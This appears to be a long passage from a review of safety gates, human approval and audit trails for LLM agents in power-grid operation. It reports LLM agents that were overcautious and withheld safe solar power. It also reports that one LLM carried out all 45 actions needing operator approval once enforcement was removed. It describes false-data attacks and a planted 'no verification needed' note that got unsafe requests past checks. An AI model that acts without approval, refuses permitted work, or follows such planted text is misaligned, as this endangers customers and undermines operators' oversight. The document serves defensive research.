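- the calculation exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

In the proof, the first two assumptions mean that a command can reach the equipment only through the gate. The gate releases a command only if f(x, a) is in S, and by the third assumption the real grid then ends up in the state f(x, a).

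Engineers can come close to meeting the first two assumptions by controlling who and what can access the equipment. The third can hold only approximately on a real grid, because measurements contain errors and a DC power flow ignores losses. The guarantee also covers only the limits in S.

### A test the gate could hardly fail

Rafy tested the gate on a standard network with 14 buses and 20 lines and transformers. The proposals came from a random generator, which Rafy set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in 500 "attack" trials and 6% of the time in 500 ordinary ones. A check of the command format released all 421 unsafe proposals in the attack trials, and a filter that looked for suspicious phrases released 210 of them. TwinGridShield released none, and it didn't block any safe actions.

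The 84% is a setting, so it doesn't measure how often hostile text would mislead an LLM. The zero is also weak evidence of safety. Rafy labeled an action unsafe if the DC model predicted a broken limit, and the gate rejects actions for the same reason, using the same loads and ratings. A correctly written gate will therefore score zero on this test, however inaccurate the DC model is. If the model doubled the rating of every line, the test would label many overloads as safe, the gate would release them, and the score would still be zero.

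Rafy acknowledges this and describes the result as confirmation that the software follows its own rule. That confirmation is useful because a programming error could have let some actions through, but more trials of the same kind would not strengthen the evidence about a real grid.

### Wrong loads and wrong ratings

In a second experiment, Rafy let the true grid differ from the gate's model. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate released. In the middle column, each bus's true load differed randomly from its recorded load by up to the stated amount. In the last column, every line's true rating was below its recorded rating by exactly that amount.

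| Size of error | Wrong loads | Ratings recorded too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Suppose opening one line would raise the flow on a neighboring line to 90 MW. The gate's records list the neighbor's limit as 100 MW, so the gate releases the command. If the true limit is 80 MW, the neighbor is now overloaded by 12.5%, even though the gate calculated the flow correctly. The gate would wrongly release any command that raised the flow to between 80 and 100 MW, but it would still block one that raised it to 120 MW. The damage from a wrong rating therefore depends on how many commands produce flows between the true and recorded limits.

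Load errors did less harm because they partly cancel. If the 90 MW goes to ten neighborhoods that draw 9 MW each, and each true load is off at random by up to 20%, the total will typically be off by only about 3 MW. But load errors can all be in the same direction. On an unexpectedly hot afternoon, all ten neighborhoods might draw 20% more than the records show, and the line would carry 108 MW. Rafy's test did not include this case, so 5.63% may be too low for a heat wave.

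The 30.09% figure could be too high or too low for a real grid. It could be too high because every rating in the trials is wrong by the same large amount, which is a harsh test. It could be too low because Rafy left out 159 of the 1,000 trials, in which the lower ratings made the grid unsafe before the agent acted. The gate, still using the higher ratings, would probably have missed those problems too.

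Utilities sometimes record ratings that are too high. *NERC FFT Reports*, by the law firm White & Case, summarizes a 2011 case in which a Wisconsin company entered 1,688 amperes into its control system for a line that should have had a rating of 1,420, which is 16% lower. The company found the mistake after three weeks, and the line never carried more than 770 amperes. White & Case's *American Electric Power Service Corporation (AEP), FERC Docket No. NP18-6* describes a longer-lasting error. A database left out some sections of tubing, so three transformer facilities had ratings that were too high for two years. Two of them exceeded the corrected emergency rating, one 3.6% of the time and the other 2.2%.

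Errors can also affect much of a network at once. A power line sags as it heats up, so its rating depends on its clearance above the ground and other objects. In FERC's *Docket No. IN21-6-000*, enforcement staff at the US energy regulator found incorrect clearance measurements on most of the main transmission lines of PacifiCorp, a utility. PacifiCorp had used these measurements to calculate its ratings. The case settled for $4.4 million, as reported in RTO Insider's *FERC, PacifiCorp Reach $4.4M Settlement in Tx Ratings Probe*.

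### Safety margins and the actions they block

The obvious remedy is to add a safety margin by making the gate's limit stricter than the recorded one. With a 20% margin, the gate in the earlier example would allow only 80 MW on the line and block the 90 MW flow.

If the record was right, though, the margin blocks useful actions. Suppose the line really can carry 100 MW and now carries 65, and a neighborhood needing 20 MW is waiting for power. Reconnecting it would bring the flow to a safe 85 MW, but the gate would block the action and leave those customers without power. Rafy recommends margins and mentions this drawback, but did not measure it.

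*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) compares two ways of correcting a small language model's commands in a simulated rural network with solar and wind power. A filter that corrected every action prevented all voltage violations, but it switched off 50.0 megawatt-hours of renewable power over 16 test days. The GridAnchor method, which steps in only when a message from one of the software agents looks wrong, also prevented all the violations and switched off 32.7 megawatt-hours. A controller that knew the true state of the grid switched off 30.0.

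Their study also shows how easily engineers can make a margin too small. Bahi and Masrur first set a voltage margin of 0.17% of the normal level, based on the errors they saw with clean data. It should have covered 95% of cases but covered only 33% of those in which GridAnchor had to correct an action. GridAnchor makes corrections when something is already wrong with the data, and its voltage estimates are less accurate then. When they recalculated the margin from such cases, it rose to 0.67% and covered 96% of the corrections on the test days.

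### When the agent and the gate use the same data

Like several candidates from one LLM, an agent and a gate may not fail independently. If both rely on the same false reading, the gate will approve the actions that the agent got wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that an action is right. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure.

Xia's example is a local network with many solar power systems. Solar output raises the voltage nearby, so the operator sometimes caps the output. An agent receives requests to lift these caps, and a request is safe if granting it keeps all voltages between 95% and 105% of normal. The operator can't measure the voltage everywhere, so software estimates it by finding the values that best fit the available measurements. Many of these measurements come from the solar systems themselves. A further test flags measurements that fit the others badly. It catches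 many isolated errors, but false readings that agree with one another can pass it, especially where there are few other instruments to check them against.

Xia's simulation keeps the true grid separate from the operator's model and uses the true grid for grading, which avoids the circularity in Rafy's first test. The network had 123 buses and 26 solar systems, and every request would put the highest voltage just above or just below the limit. With correct data, a full AC power flow check combined with the bad-data test approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. When an attacker falsified the data from all the solar systems, the combined check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. When the attacker controlled only the data from the systems making the request, it approved 39%.

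### Readings from a separate source

Xia's solution is to read smart meters near the solar systems, because their data reaches the operator by a different route. How well this works depends heavily on how the gate uses the readings.

Suppose the estimated voltage at a house is 102.9% of normal and the model predicts that lifting the cap will add 2 points. The gate approves the request because the result, 104.9%, is within the limit. But the estimate is based on false data. The true voltage, which a smart meter at the house reads correctly, is 103.3%, so lifting the cap will raise it to 105.3% and break the limit. The gate would reject the request if it added the predicted rise to the meter reading instead of the estimate. Just comparing the reading with the estimate wouldn't reveal the problem, because they differ by only 0.4 points and Xia's meters typically have an error of 0.3.

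The table shows how the checks performed. Xia's full method uses up to four meters and adds a trial step, in which the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured voltage change with the predicted change.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| AC power flow and bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
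| Same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ask the solar systems for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compare meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Add the predicted rise to the meter readings | 3% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial step | 3% | 22% |

The margins did badly partly because Xia chose requests close to the limit. All of the safe ones were within 1% of it, so a 1% margin rejected them all. Further from the limit, margins would block fewer useful actions, but so would the meter check, which rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away.

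If a request passes the meter check, the true voltage at a metered point can exceed the limit by at most the error in the meter reading plus the error in the predicted rise. In the example, a meter that read 0.3 points too low would show 103.0%, and the gate would calculate exactly 105.0% and approve. This guarantee doesn't cover points without a meter reading, so the choice of meters matters. Xia's gate reads the meters where the model predicts the largest rise. Choosing the points with the highest estimated voltage instead let through 15% of unsafe requests, because false data can make the estimate too low at a dangerous point.

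Xia also tried feeding the same four meter readings into the estimation software along with the other data, and tuned this method and the direct meter check for the same rate of false rejections. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. It blends the new readings with the false ones, and typically corrected only 16% of the error. In the example, it would move the estimate from 102.9% to about 102.96%, which is still low enough for approval. Giving little weight to data from the solar systems reduced the 32% to 10%, but someone has to suspect that data in advance.

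### Where the separate readings still fail

A meter reading does not help if the predicted rise is wrong. Xia's model at first calculated the rise partly from the output the solar systems reported, so false reports could make it too small. Attacks that exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests past the full method. Xia then changed the model to start from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker can't alter. Attacks designed against the gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through, but most of those broke the limit only slightly. Of the requests that exceeded the limit by more than half a percent, fewer than 2% got through.

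In one important case, accidental errors in the network records were harder to deal with than false data. Local power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and a small solar system connects to just one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. Smart meters don't fully correct this, because the gate looks up each meter's phase in the same records. With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Xia's full method approved 12%, compared with 28% without the trial step.

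All of these results come from one simulated network in a steady state. In practice, reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for capping solar power but may be too slow for an emergency.

### LLM agents with access to the meters

Xia also gave three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) the estimation software, the network model and the meters, and let them decide on requests without a gate. The models did better than Xia had expected. They read the meters in at least 89% of cases, and when the data were false, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. They usually noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and then reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person.

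However, their checking was voluntary. A note in the request that no verification was needed led to three unsafe approvals in 87 cases, two by Haiku and one by Sonnet. Wrong phase records led to five violations in 69 cases. When Xia applied the gate to the same decisions, it blocked seven of these eight violations. The models were also overcautious, releasing only 68–76% of the requested solar power in safe cases with correct data. A simple program that used the estimate unchecked and left the checking to the gate released 96%, but it let a few more violations through, between 3% and 9% of unsafe requests depending on the condition.

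In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could use the gate as a tool, and did so in 93% and 100% of cases respectively. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. The gate had wrongly approved nearly all of these requests, mostly because of wrong phase records. For models that already check carefully, better evidence would therefore help more than a stricter rule. The rule still matters for agents that don't check. A script that never used the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the script then released no power.

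### Voltages, oscillations and cascades

Even with perfect data, a check can miss problems that depend on quantities its calculation leaves out. TwinGridShield's DC power flow leaves out voltages and reactive power, which uses up some of a line's capacity. A line that carries 90 MW of ordinary power and 50 units of reactive power has a total load of √(90² + 50²) ≈ 103. That would exceed a limit of 100, but the DC check would count only the 90 MW.

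*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) shows mathematically that generation plans from the standard DC method never satisfy the full AC equations, even when the method allows for losses. In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, Johnson and Shin (2026) estimated that, on average across standard test networks, operators would have to adjust generators with 15.6% of the total capacity to make such plans feasible, at an extra cost of 1.1%. These figures are for plans covering a whole grid, so they don't measure how often a DC gate would give the wrong result for a single action.

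Even an AC power flow calculates only where the grid settles after an action. It doesn't show whether power will swing back and forth on the way there, or whether equipment will disconnect itself and set off further failures. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 involved both problems. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how operators successfully damped oscillations. Their actions also reduced the flow on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within its permitted range.

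Voltage later rose quickly, and generators began to disconnect. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage up further and more generators disconnected. Spain's AC lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first of three major losses. ENTSO-E found no single cause.

A DC check of the operators' earlier steps would have shown lower line flows, which look like an improvement. An AC check would have shown a higher but acceptable voltage. Predicting the collapse would have required simulating how each generator responds over time, including the voltage at which it disconnects. That simulation could also have been wrong, because many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements, according to ENTSO-E.

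### Outdated network maps

A power flow also depends on knowing which lines are in service. On August 14, 2003, the day of a major blackout in the United States and Canada, MISO, a Midwestern grid coordinator, had trouble with its estimation software for nearly four hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces this to two lines that were out of service but listed as in service in the software's model. After fixing the first problem, an analyst forgot to turn the automatic updates back on and went to lunch. When the second line failed, an operator wrongly told a colleague that it was in service. The software was fully working again at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

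MISO's software could not find a consistent solution, which at least showed that something was wrong. Xia's simulation had a similar case, in which the records showed a switch in the wrong position. An AC check approved 44% of unsafe requests without the bad-data test and none with it. But with the test, it also rejected every safe request, and would have continued to until someone corrected the records. If a check blocked every request for hours during a blackout, operators would have to restore power without it.

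Old data is especially hard to spot when all of it is equally old, because the values still agree with one another. Bahi and Masrur found this when they tested GridAnchor, which scored only 0.22 out of 1 at detecting messages that repeated earlier values. A time stamp on each measurement would catch simple delays, but not a source that attaches a new time to an old value.

### Safe steps with an unsafe result

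TwinGridShield and Xia's gate both judge one request at a time, so they can miss the problem that *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines, in which every action in a sequence looks safe on its own but the sequence produces an unsafe outcome. For example, an agent might read an internal document containing passwords and then send an email that leaks them.

Suppose three power lines supply a district that uses 80 MW, and each line can carry 100 MW. An agent disconnects one line and later a second. Both actions pass the simulator check because the last line can carry the whole load, but any fault on that line will now black out the district. The check could catch this by also simulating the loss of each remaining line.

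Other sequences depend on facts that a power flow does not include. An agent might open a switch so that a crew can repair a line, then close it an hour later to reconnect customers. Both actions would pass the power flow check, even if the crew was still working on the line.

Tests can cause harm as well. Xia's LLM agents could try out part of a request before deciding, and in 7 of the 1,027 cases in which they did, the trial pushed the voltage over the limit. The excess was at most 0.07%, but an agent that experiments on a real grid also needs a check on its experiments.

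## Human operators, audit trails and official guidance

No gate checks everything, so most designers of these systems also want a person to approve important actions. A person might know that a repair crew is still working on a line that the software has recommended switching back on. But researchers have tested the software far more than they have tested the people who would approve its recommendations, and someone approving actions in a hurry may catch few errors.

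In public statements from 2025 and 2026, utilities and government agencies describe AI that forecasts demand, inspects equipment and helps find intruders. They do not describe an LLM issuing recovery commands. Most official documents on the subject are advisory, and the European Union's binding duties for high-risk AI in power supply do not apply until December 2027.

### What utilities say they use AI for

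Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone data to manage vegetation better. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI helps utilities across the industry forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first.

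ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine-learning tools that can give operators recommendations in real time. But machine learning is a much broader category than LLMs. It includes programs that predict tomorrow's demand from past demand but can't read an incident log or write a recovery plan.

LLMs seem to work mostly at a distance from the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries on using AI with the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive models near the equipment and LLMs in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from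 the plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a tool that uses LLMs a little closer to incident response, to help utility operators detect a cyber threat and locate its source, which is the step before choosing a recovery action.

Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that a US program called the Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company, a large US utility, expects utilities to prefer tools that help their employees over tools that replace them, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*.

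Public statements can't rule out a trial that a utility has not announced, but New York's regulator may soon have better information. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the regulator ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The lists should include any LLM that a utility allows to operate equipment.

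### An LLM advises and a person acts

In the most cautious arrangement, the LLM reads alarms and measurements and suggests an action, which an operator carries out through the usual controls. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. An LLM outside that network could then recommend opening a switch but could not open it, even if an intruder had taken over the LLM.

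The intruder could still try to mislead the operator, and an honest mistake could also mislead them. For example, GridMind rated a grid with too little generation "Good", and only an attentive operator would have caught the problem.

This arrangement suits slow decisions, such as the order of repairs after a storm, because the operator has time to run a separate calculation. A control room can also try it with little disruption, because operators can ignore the LLM and work as they did before.

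### An optimizer decides and an LLM explains

Arka and colleagues used an optimizer to make the main decision. They simulated a disaster that knocked out many of a grid's phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltages and currents with precise time stamps. Repair crews can fix only a few at a time, and the operator can't see part of the grid in the meantime. In this study, a bus counts as visible if it or a neighboring bus has a working sensor.

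Ordinary software divides the grid into zones and gives each a priority score:

priority = α × importance + β × (1 − share of buses visible)

The weights α and β add up to 1. If both are 0.5, a hospital district with an importance of 1 and 80% of its buses visible scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A suburb with an importance of 0.4 and 30% of its buses visible scores 0.55, so the hospital district comes first even though the operator can already see most of it. The software divides the crews among the zones by score. An optimizer then picks the sensors that would make the most buses visible over the next three steps, and the operator reviews the first step before it goes ahead.

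The LLM, GPT-4o mini, runs these programs in the right order, explains each proposal and answers the operator's questions. It needed no more steps than a version that ran the same programs without an LLM, both on a 30-bus grid and on a 57-bus grid with 70% of the sensors broken. With 90% broken, it took 7.8% more steps on average and left 22% of runs unfinished. Some of those runs had too few crews, but in others the LLM quit when visibility stopped improving or reached its output length limit. The LLM could therefore still disrupt a recovery by stopping early, even though it never chose a sensor. A simple loop in ordinary code could run the programs instead, with the LLM used only for explanations.

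The optimizer clearly helped. Without tools, the LLM divided up the crews itself, made inconsistent choices, improved visibility by only 20–30%, and ran out of attempts.

Arka and colleagues tested the explanations by comparing them with reasons a person had written from the same data. An explanation passed if it gave the same priority zone or the same logic for dividing the crews, and invented no sensor, bus or crew numbers. All eight explanations passed, but they came from only two simulated disasters, and with so small a sample the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

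The test was also fairly lenient. In one case, the human reason for giving a zone no crews was its low priority score, while the LLM wrote that the repairs would help the least visible zones. The LLM's explanation passed, even though priority depends on importance as well as visibility. An operator who wanted to challenge the importance given to a zone would not have learned from the LLM's answer that importance affected the decision.

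Even an accurate explanation can't reveal an error in the data. The optimizer treats its map of the grid after the disaster as correct. If the storm has brought down a line that the map still shows, a sensor at one end may no longer be enough to determine the voltage at the other. The optimizer would still count the bus at the far end as visible, and the LLM would accurately explain a plan based on that error.

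### An LLM acts within limits

Mylonas and colleagues allow their LLM to act, but only through a list of approved tools. Their assistant works with a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, and separate software enforces four rules:

- only tools on the list can run;
- the LLM can take only a fixed number of steps;
- anything with side effects, such as sending a notification or changing the state of the system, needs an operator's approval;
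- every number in an answer comes from a calculation or database, never from the LLM.

When an operator approves a request, the software issues a permit that works only once and only for that user, session, tool and exact settings, so the LLM can't get approval for a harmless request and then change the details.

The researchers gave the assistant 118 tasks, including 12 kinds of misleading or hostile input. In 1,416 runs across four LLMs, the software never broke a rule. Each check took 12 to 16 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the software, the main LLM carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, and calculations supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers.

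Ordinary software enforces the rules, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the researchers wrote that software correctly, as with Rafy's first test of TwinGridShield. The comparison without the software is more informative, because it suggests that an LLM won't reliably wait for permission unless something forces it to. Following the rules also didn't guarantee a correct result. The main LLM failed about 6% of its tasks while following all four rules, and an operator could have approved a bad request.

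A Chinese team wants to widen an LLM's authority gradually. Zhu Jizhong of South China University of Technology and colleagues published the plan in the journal *Communications Engineering* in 2026. It has three stages, as 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, reports:

1. Specialized assistants help dispatchers with demanding work such as forecasting, analyzing accidents and handling emergencies.
2. The assistants spread to the control desks for demand, generation, security and markets, and work together.
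3. A hierarchy of agents coordinates the whole grid under human supervision.

The plan calls for power flow limits, a check that the grid could survive the loss of any one component, and a way for people to take over. The team wants trust to build up in low-risk situations before the agents get more control.

Utilities gain experience of emergencies slowly. To be 95% confident that an LLM's recommendations are wrong less than 1% of the time, a utility would need to see about 300 correct ones in a row. With ten serious incidents a year and one recommendation per incident, that would take 30 years, and the utility would surely have replaced the LLM long before then. It would therefore have to rely mainly on simulated incidents, which can have the same wrong ratings and missing faults as the simulator that checks the LLM.

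### Whether people can check advice in minutes

An incident may not leave enough time for human approval. In the fastest shutdown of the simulated acetone plant, after waiting for GPT-5 nano and the simulation check, an operator would have had less than three minutes to read, verify and carry out the recommendation.

A hurried operator could easily let most mistakes through. Suppose an LLM makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An operator with plenty of time might reject 8 of the wrong ones and 5 of the good ones, so that 2 of the 87 approved actions (2.3%) are wrong. In a hurry, the same operator might reject only 2 wrong ones and approve everything else. Then 8 of the 98 approved actions (8.2%) are wrong, which is not much better than the 10% with no review.

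These numbers are invented, and the studies above don't supply real ones. Arka and colleagues describe their comparison as a check on faithfulness, not a user study. Mylonas and colleagues counted how often the software waited for approval, which doesn't show whether an operator would have been right to give it. A better trial would give working operators the same simulated incidents with and without an LLM's advice, plant mistakes in some of the advice, and vary the time limit. The main result would be the share of planted mistakes that operators approved.

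CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss a danger because the system missed it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The guidance gives no figures for either harm. The loss of manual skill would matter a great deal here because many of these systems hand control back to a person when the LLM fails, which would tend to happen in the hardest incidents.

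More time won't help much if the operator sees only the data that the LLM saw. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare an AI system's output with other evidence, such as readings from a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear at the machine. Xia likewise found that the software gate worked far better with readings from separate meters.

Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. If the LLM proposes wiping a disk, waiting is fine because the disk can be wiped later, but a delay could be disastrous in an overheating reactor. One solution is for people to approve some actions in advance. For example, software could disconnect an infected office laptop at once and tell the operator afterwards, because the laptop is easy to reconnect. In the reactor, a conventional safety system should act without waiting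 for either the LLM or the operator.

### What an audit trail has to record

If an approved action goes wrong, investigators need to find out why. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. This is one person's judgment, but a commentary in Utility Dive makes a similar point about security monitoring. It describes an AI tool that reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, and argues that most utilities could not show an auditor why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. If the tool were wrong about one in a thousand of these, it would miss nine or ten real problems a day.

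Suppose an LLM recommends opening a power line, an operator approves, and the neighboring line overloads. Several explanations are possible, and checking each one requires a different record.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Measurements and grid map that the LLM received, with their times | The data were wrong or out of date |
| The prompt, the version of the LLM and its original answer | The LLM misread correct data |
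| The simulator's inputs and results | The calculation missed the overload |
| What the operator saw, and the times of display and approval | The warning never appeared, or the operator had no time to read it |
| The command sent and the equipment's response | A different switch opened |

Keeping the LLM's original answer is important because running the LLM again may not reproduce it. CISA and its partners point out that LLMs usually include some randomness. They also want logs to identify the AI system separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, a command from the LLM could look as if the operator had typed it.

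Asking the LLM to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for these records. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish testable evidence from a story that makes an outcome sound reasonable. They recommend logs that show any tampering, which matters especially after a cyberattack because the intruder could have edited ordinary logs. They also recommend recording changes to the system's rules and memory, so that investigators can tell which version was in use.

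The system by Mylonas and colleagues records much of this. It logs each tool use with its settings, time and result, along with the operator's approvals, and the researchers checked their four rules against this log instead of the LLM's account. A log can't show whether an operator thought about a request before approving it, but the time between display and approval gives a hint, since two seconds is too short to check a switching plan properly.

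### Binding rules

New York's binding order requires utilities to describe their uses of AI and their policies for it, but does not limit what they may use it for. The regulator will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks. Its concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, as Robb (2026) testified in March 2026. Its cybersecurity standards contain no provisions for or against AI because almost all of them predate generative AI, according to a blog post on Energy Central. The existing duties still apply, so a utility that must monitor its network and document the results has to do so even when an AI tool sorts the alerts.

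The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in a few other kinds of infrastructure. Chemical plants are not on that list. Operators of high-risk systems must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems. Each system's design must let those people stop or override it, and must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

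These duties are not yet in effect. An amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

Much will depend on what counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the network recovery planner by Hammar and colleagues probably wouldn't count, even at a power company. An LLM that chooses which power line to open to prevent equipment damage seems more likely to count. It is less clear whether an LLM that only advises an operator would.

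### Advice and government testbeds

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Safety here means physical safety, so the advice would weigh heavily against letting an LLM choose new temperature targets for a faulty reactor, but would not rule out asking one which office server to restore first.

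For uses that remain, the guidance recommends keeping a person involved in critical decisions and limiting AI's ability to control equipment on its own. Companies should set thresholds for switching back to conventional automation or manual control, include AI failures in their incident response plans, and test the system on separate equipment before using it in a working plant. Before taking these steps, they should ask whether an established tool would do the job. The question applies to several of the systems that lost to simple rules or search programs.

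Industry and reliability bodies take a similar position in documents that do not have the force of law. Texas RE (2026), which oversees reliability standards in Texas, presents AI as support for human decisions. The International Society of Automation (2025) treats generative AI separately from older machine learning and proposes "bright-line criteria" to inform regulators.

The U.S. government is also building testbeds for these systems. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir, which evaluates AI models for energy operations and planning. Stormbreaker, an extension for LLMs and AI agents, followed in July, and the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of using it.

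Researchers could change a single part of the setup, such as the instructions, tools or simulated environment, and measure the effect. This could settle questions that several studies left open, such as whether a team of LLM agents does better than a single one. They could also make a task harder until the LLM fails. For example, a test could begin with one broken line and add more, which would show an operator roughly when to stop relying on the LLM's advice.

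The announcement reports no results yet. It lists the model, instructions, prompts, tools and environment among the factors that affect performance, but not the operator. Measuring how often human operators approve bad recommendations will require trials that include them.
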